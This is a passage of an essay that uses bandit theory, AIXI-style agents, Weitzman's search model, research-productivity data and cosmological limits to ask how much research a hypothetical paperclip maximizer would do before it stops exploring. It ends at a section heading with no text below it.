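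A lever's index is the smallest guaranteed payoff per pull that the agent would take instead of trying that lever. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe this as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. With a discount factor of 0.9, lever B's index starts at about 12.7 because a payout might reveal that B is a good lever. The index falls to 11 after one blank and to about 8.7 after two. A's index is always 10, so the agent abandons B after two blanks, just as the agent with ten pulls does.

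Scully and Terenin illustrate the index with a puzzle that resembles research more closely, because trying an option produces only knowledge. An agent has one open box containing a prize of 10 and two closed boxes that each cost 1 to open. Box 1 contains 14 with probability one half, and box 2 contains 18 with probability one fifth. Otherwise they are empty. The agent may open as many boxes as it likes but keeps only one prize.

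If the agent could open only one more box, box 1 would be the better choice, with an expected result of 11 against 10.6 for box 2. But it can open the other box if the first disappoints, so it does better to start with box 2, which gives 11.4 against 11.3 for starting with box 1. An agent that considers only its next experiment can therefore do the wrong experiment first. The indices, which are the prize sizes at which opening each box would just break even, give the right order without this calculation. They are 12 for box 1 and 13 for box 2.

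Under the same rule, the agent stops once its best prize is larger than the index of every closed box. If it already had a 14, it would leave box 2 closed, although that box might contain 18. A one-in-five chance of gaining 4 more is worth 0.8, and opening the box costs 1. This puzzle involves no discounting, so even a patient agent can have reason to leave a better option undiscovered.

The rule is optimal under fewer conditions when an agent can pull levers repeatedly. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) notes that the proof needs both geometric discounting and an endless supply of pulls, and gives a two-lever case with a limited supply where the index picks the wrong lever. A paperclip maximizer doesn't discount and has a limited supply of pulls, so the proof doesn't cover it. It can still use the index as an approximation, which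 performed almost identically to the best policy in small simulations.

### Settling on the worse lever forever

The economist Michael Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a shop that doesn't know how demand depends on price and can learn about a price only by charging it. He showed that a shop following the best possible policy can settle on the worse price and charge it forever, because after some bad luck the other price no longer seems worth another trial. Later economists found the same incomplete learning in much more general bandit problems.

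Rothschild's shop discounts the future, but a maximizer need not. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, calls it a myth that the Gittins rule always leads to incomplete learning. F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that the undiscounted version leads to complete learning. It can be rational for an agent to keep checking if it values the distant future as much as the present and has infinitely many pulls.

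The maximizer doesn't discount, but its remaining stock is finite, and a finite stock limits exploration much as discounting does. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) analyzes a choice between a safe lever and a risky one in a model where the agent learns the truth for certain only if it spends infinite time on the risky lever. A maximizer in that position has to stop while it is still uncertain, and can at most make the remaining uncertainty very small.

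### An ideal agent that stops

Bandits are a narrow test, because a real maximizer would choose among long plans in a world whose rules it doesn't fully know. The usual theoretical model of such an agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. No real computer could run AIXI, which considers every world that a computer program could simulate, gives simpler worlds more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

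*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as solving the tradeoff between exploration and exploitation implicitly. AIXI has no separate instruction to explore, so it explores exactly when it expects exploring to increase its reward. Hutter conjectured that AIXI would therefore act optimally, on average and in the long run, in any computable world. Laurent Orseau disproved this by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some worlds, as Lattimore and Hutter report in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). They found the result somewhat surprising, since people normally assume that such agents handle exploration in a principled way.

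*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a simplified example. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown step and a reward of 1 every time after that, but there is a 50 percent chance that this step never comes. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9. Trying the uncertain action on the first step raises its expected score from 0.5 to 0.5875, so it must explore early on. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to one in 103. Another try would bring its expected score to about 0.455 at most, which is below the 0.5 it gets from the first action, so it never tries again.

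This agent stops mainly because it discounts future rewards. Without the discount and with a million steps left, it could wait until step 200 and try again. The chance that the action had started yielding rewards by then would be about 0.5 percent. Success would bring almost half a million units, so trying again would gain about 2,400 units on average and sacrifice half a unit. A paperclip maximizer in this position would keep checking at longer and longer intervals until little of its time was left.

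Patience doesn't help an agent with a bad enough prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews proofs that some priors keep AIXI from ever acting optimally. For almost any tolerable policy, there is a prior under which AIXI follows that policy forever, even if a better policy exists. The prior only has to give enough weight to worlds where any departure from the policy is disastrous. AIXI then never departs, so it never sees evidence that the disaster would not have happened.

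### Demanding success in every world

One response is to require more of the agent. Lattimore and Hutter defined two standards, both of which apply to every computable world that the agent might find itself in. Let V* be the best expected future reward available from the agent's current position, and V the expected future reward of what it actually does. Then

- *strong asymptotic optimality* means that V* − V approaches zero as time goes on
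- *weak asymptotic optimality* means that the average of V* − V over all steps so far approaches zero

Under the weak standard, the agent can make serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare enough. Both standards compare the agent with the best it could do from where it is now, so an agent that has ruined itself beyond repair counts as optimal, because nothing it could do would help.

Several agents satisfy these standards by exploring for the sake of information. They measure what they learn by how far an observation changes their beliefs:

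information gain = Σ w(ν | after) · log [ w(ν | after) / w(ν | before) ]

Here ν (nu) is a possible world and *w* is the probability the agent gives it. In the lever example, the agent has one bit of uncertainty about whether B is good, and the first pull of B has an expected gain of about 0.31 bits.

Tor Lattimore and Hutter designed BayesExp, which explores whenever the expected gain exceeds a slowly falling threshold. Its bursts of exploration get longer over time, and it satisfies the weak standard. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, short for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner", which satisfies the strong standard. Inq plans "expeditions" of every length, each as informative as possible. It follows an expedition with a probability proportional to the expected information gain, up to a cap that is lower for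 longer expeditions. It decides again at each step whether to continue, because an agent that committed to long expeditions would keep sacrificing reward.

Cohen and colleagues compared a simplified Inq with BayesExp and a Thompson sampling agent, which picks a world at random according to its beliefs and acts as if that world were real. They tested the agents in small grid worlds where a single cell gave a reward 75 percent of the time. On a 10 by 10 grid, all three did about equally well. On a 20 by 20 grid, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and beat the Thompson agent, which wandered when the world it picked had the reward too far away to plan for. These simulations confirm that looking for information is a practical way to explore, but they are far too simple to indicate how long a maximizer would keep doing it.

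### Why the information runs out

Inq explores less and less because its prior has finite entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain the agent is at the start about which world it is in, and the agent can't expect to gain more information about this in total than that amount. A list of 1,024 equally likely worlds has an entropy of 10 bits. An infinite list can also have finite entropy. If the first world has probability 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, the entropy is 2 bits.

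If infinitely many expeditions each had an expected gain above some fixed amount, the gains would add up to more than the entropy. So the expected gain must approach zero, and Inq's probability of exploring approaches zero with it. But the agent may never finish collecting a finite amount of information, because it can keep learning a little less each century.

The entropy also measures only uncertainty about which world is real. An agent that knows a coin is fair can toss it forever and record a new bit each time without learning anything more about the world's rules. Inq would also resolve uncertainties that have nothing to do with paperclips, such as the history of a moon's craters.

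### Stopping and never stopping

Lattimore and Hutter write that a strongly optimal agent "must eventually stop exploring". Cohen and colleagues later proved that such an agent tries everything infinitely often. Both claims can be true if "stop" means that the share of steps spent exploring approaches zero. If an agent explores at step *t* with probability 1/*t*, that probability approaches zero, but the expected number of explorations grows without limit, reaching about 14 in the first million steps, 21 in the first billion and 28 in the first trillion.

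A deterministic agent, which always takes the same action after the same history, can also explore ever more rarely without stopping, for example at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. But it is certain to explore at those steps, whereas an agent that randomizes can let its probability of exploring approach zero. This difference helps explain how Inq can exist although Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no agent can be strongly optimal. Their theorem covers deterministic agents, and they prove it by constructing, for each agent, a world in which it is not strongly optimal.

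In the proof, "up" gives a reward of half a unit and "down" gives none, so after some date a strongly optimal agent must stop choosing "down" for long stretches. The proof then introduces a second world, identical except that a long enough stretch of "down" after that date unlocks a full unit per step forever. The agent never tries such a stretch, so it never discovers the larger reward. This construction works only because the agent's behavior is predictable, so the date can be known in advance. Inq has no such date because it acts at random and never rules out another long stretch of "down".

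Discounting doesn't explain the difference, since the 2011 theorem covers all computable discount functions, including the geometric ones that Inq can use. But Inq's guarantee holds only if its discounting keeps it from becoming more and more farsighted with age. Lattimore and Hutter examined one discount function that makes an agent's planning horizon grow in proportion to its age, and showed that no deterministic policy satisfies even the weak standard under it. They believe, but did not prove, that the result extends to other functions of this kind. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can satisfy the strong standard. If they are right, a maximizer that doesn't discount the future can't have the same guarantee as Inq.

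### Curiosity and the cat

The standards have another drawback. Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent satisfying the strong standard will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a huge amount of power over its surroundings to be unable to destroy itself. Even a pen gives a person the means to injure themselves, so removing every such means would leave them able to do very little. A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers weakly optimal agents.

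The proof relies on the "No Heaven" assumption, that in the real world no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Suppose the agent has tried some foolish action a thousand times and plans never to try it again. There is a computable world that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which the next attempt brings maximal reward forever. The agent has to become optimal in that world as well, so it has to try the action again. The same argument applies after a million attempts, and to every action and every finite plan a computer could specify.

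Some of those plans are dangerous. If the agent keeps getting opportunities to run a plan that destroys it with a probability of at least 1 percent, its chance of surviving *n* such runs is at most 0.99ⁿ. This limit is about one in 23,000 after a thousand runs and approaches zero as the runs continue, so the agent can avoid eventual destruction only if it stops getting such opportunities.

As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. The three conclude that AIXI's decision to stop exploring seems reasonable by comparison. They propose an agent that leaves its exploring to a trusted mentor, but a maximizer that controls everything has no such mentor.

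The theorem concerns infinite time and gives no estimate of how long the agent survives. A maximizer with a finite stock of matter might use it up before exploration destroyed the agent, but it would still have wasted some of that matter on plans it expected to fail.

### Which kind of agent is the maximizer?

Like AIXI, a paperclip maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected yield, though it doesn't discount future paperclips and has a finite stock of resources. Inq and BayesExp sometimes give up expected reward to learn more, which the maximizer never does. It also wouldn't rebuild itself as Inq to guard against a bad prior, because it would judge the change using that same prior and expect it to waste paperclips.

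Recent theory still treats the extra exploration as something a designer has to add. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests remedying AIXI's failures with a component such as Thompson sampling. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) adds random exploration to Self-AIXI, a variant that predicts the value of its own actions. It credits Wyeth (2025) with observing that an earlier attempt to prove Self-AIXI's long-run optimality relied on unjustified assumptions. The added exploration allows a proof without them. The modified agent explores at a fixed rate forever, so it only comes close to optimal behavior. If it explored 1 percent of the time, its research share would never fall below 1 percent. A paperclip maximizer would have no reason to accept such a rule once it expected exploring to yield fewer paperclips than production.

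So the maximizer can stop exploring while better methods still exist. Having a galaxy left to convert makes it extremely persistent, so it is unlikely to abandon a good method because of a few unlucky trials. It is more likely to miss a good method by dismissing it from the start or never thinking of it.

### Would a better searcher be more easily bored?

Some critics of Yudkowsky's prediction argue that optimal search involves endless exploration. They cite Lévy flights, a pattern of many short moves and occasional very long ones, which they say both fruit flies and coast guards use because it is mathematically optimal. On this view, human boredom roughly approximates the best exploration algorithm, and a superintelligence would approximate it more closely and therefore have a better kind of boredom.

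The optimality results for Lévy flights compare ways of moving during a search, typically for sparse targets whose locations the searcher doesn't know. They don't settle how long the search should last. A coast guard crew goes home once it has found the missing sailor or given up hope. A fruit fly keeps searching because it eats what it finds and gets hungry again. The maximizer would likewise use up any matter it found, but it could reuse a production method. It might therefore keep searching for stray matter long after it had stopped looking for better ways to make paperclips.

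Another reply is that the variety in a game tends to disappear as play approaches perfection. For chess endings with only a few pieces, computers have worked out the best result from every position. A perfect player looks up the move and needs none of the ideas that make chess interesting to people. Critics answer that the universe may have no single winning strategy, particularly if it contains other intelligent life. The comparison with endgames works best when the rules are fixed and the player knows them completely, so it is weaker while the maximizer is still discovering what its technology can do.

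## How far can the technology for making paperclips be improved?

An agent can often calculate the limits of a technology long before it reaches them. A kilogram of matter can't become more than a thousand one-gram paperclips, however good the factory. A method is near-optimal when the best method that physics allows would yield only slightly more. The maximizer can check this by comparing its current yield with the limit, even if it doesn't know how to build anything better.

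### Yield, energy, speed and reliability

Yield is the share of the available matter that ends up as paperclips, and it can't exceed 100 percent.

The agent also needs energy to lift matter out of a star's gravity, refine it and bend it into paperclips. It can get this energy by fusing the star's hydrogen and helium into heavier elements. Fusing the whole Sun into iron would release over a thousand times the energy needed to pull the Sun apart, so saving energy at a star soon adds very few paperclips. Saving energy matters more on a probe that carries its own fuel.

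Production speed is limited by the speed of light and by how fast a factory's surface can radiate heat. To fuse the whole Sun in a million years, the factory would have to radiate about 100,000 times as much power as the Sun does now. Going faster requires more radiators, which are worth building only to the extent that delay reduces the number of paperclips the factory can make.

Reliability is the share of machines and products that work, so an agent at 99 percent can gain only about one percent more. But Yudkowsky's maximizer counts paperclips multiplied by the seconds they last, so it also cares about durability, which may have much more room to improve. A paperclip in cold, empty space doesn't rust, and it might last until its protons decay, though no experiment has observed proton decay. Doubling the life of every paperclip would be worth as much as doubling their number, so this agent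 might have more to learn about storing paperclips than about making them.

### One star's worth of paperclips

In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun expects a civilization devoted to paperclips to do science and engineering on a vast scale. He imagines it asking, for example, whether it could fuse lighter elements into iron economically. For an agent with a single Sun-like star, the answer matters more than all later improvements in yield combined.

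The Sun has a mass of about 2 × 10³³ grams, nearly all of it hydrogen and helium. Iron makes up about 0.13 percent, which is still over a thousand times as much iron as the Earth contains. If the agent could fuse everything else into iron, it could make about 760 times as many paperclips as it could from the Sun's existing iron. The fusion would convert about 0.7 percent of the mass into energy.

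| Method | One-gram paperclips | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the iron already present | 2.6 × 10³⁰ | |
| Fusion plant that turns 60 percent of the star into paperclips | 1.2 × 10³³ | About 460-fold |
| Perfect fusion plant | 2.0 × 10³³ | About 1.7-fold |

The 60 percent is an assumption. If the first plant reached only 5 percent, it would bring a 38-fold gain and leave a 20-fold gain for later research. In either case, the total gain can't exceed about 760-fold, which leaves room for only nine doublings. This limit gives a physical reason for the diminishing returns that *In Praise of Boredom* assumes.

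The breakthrough would be in engineering. The Sun will never get hot enough to make iron, but much heavier stars do, and so do exploding white dwarfs. A typical white dwarf explosion produces about half a solar mass of radioactive nickel, most of which decays into iron within a year. The agent therefore knows that fusion can produce iron, but it has to learn how to do this without scattering the product across space.

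The ceiling also depends on what counts as a paperclip. Arun imagines machines that save material by making smaller ones. A one-gram paperclip contains about 10²² atoms, so an agent free to choose the size could gain far more by shrinking its paperclips than by fusing the matter in stars. Unknown physics might also supply new raw materials and raise the ceiling.

### How close to the ceiling the agent gets

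From the ceiling, the agent can work out how much it could gain, but not how much work the gain would take. Economists often model invention as a series of random draws. Each attempt produces a method with a random yield, and the inventor keeps the best one so far.

Suppose that yields are spread evenly between 0 and 1, where 1 is the ceiling, and that the best method so far has yield *y*. The next attempt beats it with probability 1 − *y*, and by (1 − *y*)/2 on average when it does. The expected gain from one more attempt is therefore

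(1 − y)² / 2

If each attempt uses up a trillionth (10⁻¹²) of the agent's matter, the agent keeps trying until the expected gain from another attempt falls to 10⁻¹². This happens when its best method is within 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ of the ceiling, which takes about 700,000 attempts on average. Together, these attempts use up less than a millionth of the matter.

Nearly all of the improvement comes early. After *K* attempts, the best yield averages K/(K + 1), which is 90 percent after nine attempts and 99 percent after 99. The remaining 700,000 or so attempts raise that average by less than one percentage point.

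An agent with 10,000 times as much matter would make about 70 million attempts and get a hundred times closer to the ceiling. It would do a hundred times as much research, but the share of its resources spent on research would be a hundred times smaller. This is the same square-root pattern as in the furnace example.

Assuming an even spread is optimistic, because it makes excellent methods as common as mediocre ones. Suppose instead that a process has five steps, each with a random loss between 0 and 1, and that the loss of the whole process equals that of its worst step. A process is then excellent only if all five steps are. If the agent can test only complete processes, and each attempt uses the same resources as before, it stops about 1.3 percent short of the ceiling after about two billion attempts. If it can test the steps separately, about 700,000 attempts on each will bring all five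 within a few millionths of perfection. How close the agent gets to the ceiling therefore depends heavily on whether it can break its problems into parts.

### Trying the long shots first

Real research projects differ in cost, duration and promise. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out the best order in which to try them, and the earlier puzzle about two closed boxes is a case of his problem. He gave each project a reservation price *z*, which is the same break-even prize as the index in that puzzle:

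c = β · E[max(x − z, 0)] − (1 − β) · z

Here *c* is the cost of the project, *x* is its uncertain reward, and β is a discount for the time the project takes. With no discounting, β is 1 and the last term disappears. For evenly spread yields, the formula then gives the same stopping point as before.

In Weitzman's example, a research department is choosing between two technologies and will use only one. The safe technology costs less to develop, takes less time, and has both a higher average reward and a better worst case. Yet developing the risky one first is the best plan, worth 56.3 compared with 55.9 for the opposite order. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey, gives the intuition for a similar case: the searcher learns more about what to do next by opening the risky box first.

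A project's reservation price depends on its cost, how long it takes, and how good and how likely its best outcomes are. Outcomes below the reservation price don't affect it, however bad they are. Suppose the agent's current method, which uses existing iron, has a yield of 1. A fusion project has a one percent chance of raising this to 460 and costs 0.1, so its reservation price is 460 − 0.1/0.01, or 450. A project to refine the current method has a 90 percent chance of raising the yield to 1.05 and costs 0.01, so its reservation price is about 1.04. The agent tries fusion first, even though the project will probably fail.

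Weitzman observes that a searcher's standards fall as the search goes on, because it tries the best opportunities first. A maximizer's research would therefore become less ambitious, shifting from mostly gambles on large gains to mostly small refinements.

The factor β can also stand for the chance that a project avoids a catastrophe that destroys all rewards. If an agent's method is at 99 percent of the ceiling, even a project otherwise certain to reach the ceiling would not justify more than a one percent risk of losing everything. If the gap is one millionth of the ceiling, the acceptable risk is one in a million. An agent close to the ceiling would therefore give up dangerous experiments even if they used no resources.

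Weitzman's model leaves out much of what a maximizer would do. Its searcher can't run projects in parallel, abandon one halfway, or use a method while still looking for a better one. It also can't learn about one project from another or discover new projects as it goes. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) showed that a reservation-price rule remains optimal for many kinds of learning. New projects are a bigger problem, since an agent that has finished every project on its list would have to resume searching if a discovery added more.

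### If there were no ceiling

The results change if yields have no upper limit. In a Pareto distribution, very high yields are rare but not negligible. Here, the chance that a method has a yield above *x* is 1/x², where 1 is the yield of the worst method. Whenever the agent finds a new best method, it has a one in four chance of being at least twice as good as the old one, no matter how good the old one was.

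An exponential distribution also has no upper limit, but its tail is much thinner. The table compares three agents that decide after every attempt whether to continue.

| Spread of yields | Each attempt uses 10⁻¹² of the matter | Each attempt uses 10⁻¹⁶ of the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Even, with a ceiling | Stops within 1.4 millionths of the ceiling; research share 0.00007% | Stops within 14 billionths of the ceiling; research share 0.0000007% |
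| Exponential | Holds out for 24 times the average yield; research share about 4% | Holds out for 33 times the average yield; research share about 3% |
| Pareto | Holds out for a million times the worst yield; research share about 40% | Holds out for 100 million times the worst yield; research share about 40% |

With a Pareto distribution, when attempts take a smaller share of the agent's resources, it only keeps searching for something better, so its research share never falls as it gets richer. This is the clearest exception to the claim that a rich agent spends a negligible share on research. Even this agent eventually stops doing research, because it has finite matter and wants to turn some of it into paperclips.

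Economists have studied unlimited distributions to explain why economies keep growing. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, modeled researchers as drawing production techniques from probability distributions, with only the best technique for each product in use. In an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), he showed why progress slows if the distribution stays fixed. The hundredth idea has a one in a hundred chance of being the best so far, and the millionth has one in a million. On average, a trillion ideas include only about twice as many record-breakers as a million.

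Record-breaking ideas arrive at a steady rate only if research keeps growing exponentially. Kortum also showed that a steady rate of records produces steady percentage growth only if the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution. He adds in a footnote that if neither the population nor its skills grow, the economy reaches a state in which nobody does research and productivity stops rising. This happens because better ideas keep getting harder to find while the market for them stays the same size. For a maximizer, the matter it expects to convert takes the place of the market, so the same logic would apply once its expansion ended.

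Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, showed that growth doesn't require a Pareto distribution if ideas are combinations of earlier ideas. If a recipe can include or leave out each of *N* ingredients, there are 2ᴺ possible recipes. Three hundred ingredients give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ recipes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If *N* grows exponentially, researchers can try so many recipes that even a thin-tailed distribution produces exponential growth.

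This may not give the maximizer endless research. Jones also proved that after a large number *K* of independent draws, the chance that the next one is a new record is roughly 1/*K* for any continuous distribution, with or without an upper limit. The distribution affects only the size of the improvement. If yields have a ceiling, combining ingredients brings the agent close to it sooner. With evenly spread yields, each extra ingredient doubles the number of recipes and halves the expected gap, so an agent that could evaluate every recipe made from 40 ingredients would be about a trillionth short of the ceiling.

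Evaluating every possible recipe may be impossible. Jones answers that researchers can discard most bad recipes quickly, as chess grandmasters discard bad moves. Recipes that share ingredients probably also have similar yields, so their yields are not independent. An agent could use these similarities to decide where to look, but it would learn very little from testing a trillion near-copies of a mediocre recipe.

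### The human record

The only available data on how research productivity changes over time come from human research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology or an economy divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. The paper finds that research productivity was falling sharply in nearly every case it examined.

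The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The growth rate stayed near 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, while the number of researchers needed to sustain it rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7 percent a year. Yields of major American crops grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has grown about 20-fold since the 1930s, but growth is no faster. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up study in 2020 reached similar conclusions outside the United States.

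The main objection is to how Bloom and colleagues define an idea. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, points out that Bloom and colleagues assume each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity in chips rose 64,197-fold rather than falling 18-fold. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues count years of life saved rather than percentage growth, which Guzey and colleagues consider inconsistent. *Should-Read*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, also questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their definition for convenience, and that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

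Another objection is that growth depends on more than ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. They found that the average number of patents per unit of research input increased, and that the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady. They found a decline instead in the part of firms' growth that patents don't explain.

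*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an Asterisk magazine article about a 2025 version of the study, reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50 percent since 1977. The ratio varies too much to be sure that it rose, but it clearly did not collapse. Firms also produced three times as many "breakthrough" patents per research dollar, meaning patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The article concludes that markets have become worse at rewarding innovative firms. Patents are an imperfect measure, though, since legal reforms may have changed what people patent. Jones instead interprets the growing number of patents as a sign that the typical new idea is a smaller improvement than before.

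### Why this says little about paperclips

The dispute about units largely disappears for a paperclip maximizer, because raising its yield from 50 to 51 percent of the ceiling adds as many paperclips as raising it from 98 to 99. Percentage growth is a poor measure for any product with a ceiling, because that growth has to end whether or not ideas are hard to find. If a fusion plant that began at 60 percent of the ceiling improved as fast as American crops did, it would reach the ceiling in about 34 years, and research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, would then be zero.

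Falling research productivity also doesn't show how far away a ceiling is. New records become rarer at the same rate whether or not yields have a limit, so we would expect each improvement to take more research in both cases. The chip industry went through more than 20 doublings between 1971 and 2014, and each took more research than the last. An observer in 1990 who saw only this increase in research could not have known that more than half of the doublings were still to come. The maximizer can get a better estimate of its ceiling by calculating it from physics.

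The national figures are even less relevant, because an economy can change what it makes. Guzey and colleagues quote Bloom as saying it is "pretty obvious that individual areas are going to slow down", and that the question is whether enough new fields appear to make up for this. People who have enough food start wanting telephones. A paperclip maximizer could replace its methods completely, as engineers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors, but it would never want a different product.

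Some of the slowdown may also have causes that wouldn't affect a singleton. If weaker firms keep their customers while better ones fail to grow, good methods go unused. A maximizer that controls every factory can adopt a better method in each one as soon as news of it arrives, provided that the gain justifies rebuilding the factory.

Large power transformers are an example of a mature technology near its limit. They already pass on more than 99 percent of the energy they receive, so no discovery can raise their output by more than about one percent. Engineers still do research on them, partly because buyers also want transformers that are cheaper, quieter, smaller and less likely to catch fire. A maximizer would have no use for a quieter transformer, and would want a cheaper or safer one only if it led to more paperclips.

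## How much research is worth its cost when a universe is at stake?

An improvement of one part in a trillion would make no practical difference to a transformer manufacturer. If a paperclip maximizer had ten billion trillion stars to convert, the same improvement would yield as many extra paperclips as ten billion more stars. The smallest improvement worth looking for therefore depends on how much matter the agent has left to convert.

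Cosmology sets an upper limit on that amount. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, even light leaving now could never reach the most distant galaxies. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region we can still influence the "affectable universe". It is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light-years and contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those in the observable universe. Ord estimates that it has between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, with an average mass half that of the Sun. The calculations below use 10²² stars. The volume that probes can reach grows as the cube of their speed, so at a tenth of the speed of light, the agent would get a thousandth as much matter.

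### The allocation rule

A research project is worth doing if

p × g × R > c

Here *p* is the chance that the project succeeds, *g* is the fraction by which success would raise the yield, *R* is the remaining stock, and *c* is how much of that stock the project uses up. Both *R* and *c* can be counted in stars. The rule leaves out the small loss from having *c* fewer stars to convert afterward, which matters only when a project uses a large part of the stock.

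The table applies the rule to three imaginary projects. The last relies on Ord's observation that dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up about 98 percent of all matter, and that nobody knows how to use either. An agent that learned to turn both into paperclips would have about 50 times as much usable matter.

| Project | Chance of success | Gain | Worth doing if it uses less than |
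|---|---|---|---|
| Refine an existing factory | 90 percent | One part in a billion | 9 trillion stars |
| Develop a new process | One in a million | 1 percent | 100 trillion stars |
| Use dark matter and intergalactic gas | One in a billion | 49-fold | 490 trillion stars |

The least likely project has the highest expected value, but that result depends on how accurate the agent's estimate of a one in a billion chance is. If the true chance is one in a billion billion, the project is worth only about 490,000 stars, a billionth of the figure in the table. An agent with this much at stake would have reason to work hard at estimating small probabilities before committing stars to projects that depend on them.

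### Paid for once, used everywhere

The rule multiplies the gain by the whole stock but counts the resources used for research only once, because knowledge is what the economist Paul Romer calls a nonrival input. Many factories can use the same chemical process, chip design or metallurgical formula at once. The first use takes a lot of resources, but later uses take no more. By contrast, ten billion furnaces take ten billion times as much material as one.

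If the agent's stock doubles, every possible discovery becomes twice as valuable and no harder to make. The agent will then do more research, but usually not twice as much, because it has already done the most rewarding projects. Suppose that using 100 stars for research would leave its methods 1 percent short of the best possible, and that each doubling of the number of stars used halves the gap. If the agent has 10²² stars to convert, the best amount to use for research is 10¹¹ stars, which is about as many as a large galaxy contains but only one hundred-billionth of the stock.

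A single star would support far more research than humans have ever done. The Sun gives off about 30 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, and one such star would be one part in 10²² of the agent's stars.

Applying a discovery can also use up material, though. A gain of one part in 10²² is about 100,000 tonnes of extra paperclips per star, roughly the mass of an aircraft carrier. If refitting the factories around each star used up more than that, the agent would leave them as they were. Because refitting uses material at every star, the rule should subtract that loss from *g*. A new design is most valuable when it arrives before the factory is built, since no refit is needed.

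### When research holds everything up

Suppose the agent can't begin expanding until it finishes some piece of research. While it waits, galaxies keep moving out of reach. Ord calculates that the affectable universe loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year. A year of research is therefore worth the wait if it raises the expected yield by more than one part in five billion.

While it delays, the agent loses about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. That is a tiny fraction of what remains, and the agent should compare this fraction, rather than the number of galaxies, with its gain in yield. It would lose about 0.02 percent of the galaxies within reach after a million years of delay, about 2 percent after 100 million years, about 20 percent after a billion, and about 80 percent after ten billion.

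These figures allow a long period of preparation but not an endless one. Suppose again that an agent tries random methods with yields spread evenly up to a ceiling, but each attempt now takes time instead of matter. The agent keeps trying until another attempt is no longer worth the wait.

| Length of each attempt | Average total delay | Galaxies lost | Distance from the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
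| 1 year | 50,000 years | 0.001 percent | Within 0.002 percent |
| 1,000 years | 1.6 million years | 0.03 percent | Within 0.06 percent |
| 10 million years | 160 million years | 3 percent | Within 6 percent |

The last row fits Tyler's point about galaxy-scale experiments. An agent that had to test its probes one at a time, on ten-million-year voyages, would have reason to leave while its methods were still noticeably imperfect. But it would try to run its tests in parallel, since a thousand probes launched together take no longer than one. Only experiments that depend on earlier results would have to add to the delay.

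Safety can justify waiting too. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that every second of delay in colonizing our local supercluster of galaxies forgoes more than 10²⁹ potential human lives, if those lives were simulated on computers. But he concludes that reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. By Ord's figures, the same reduction would justify a delay of about 50 million years. Bostrom is concerned with human welfare, but his argument applies to any goal that adds up across the universe and doesn't discount the future, including maximizing paperclips.

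Bostrom worries about the energy wasted while suns shine on empty rooms. That would hardly concern the maximizer, because it mostly needs matter, and fusing hydrogen into helium is the first step toward making iron. It would be more concerned about the matter lost when heavy stars collapse into black holes before it arrives.

All of this assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. Ord notes that observations fit this model but don't yet exclude others. If the acceleration stopped, no galaxy would become permanently unreachable, which would remove the main reason not to wait. If the acceleration instead grew fast enough, it would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms in a "Big Rip". The agent would then have a deadline and much more reason to hurry.

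### When research runs alongside expansion

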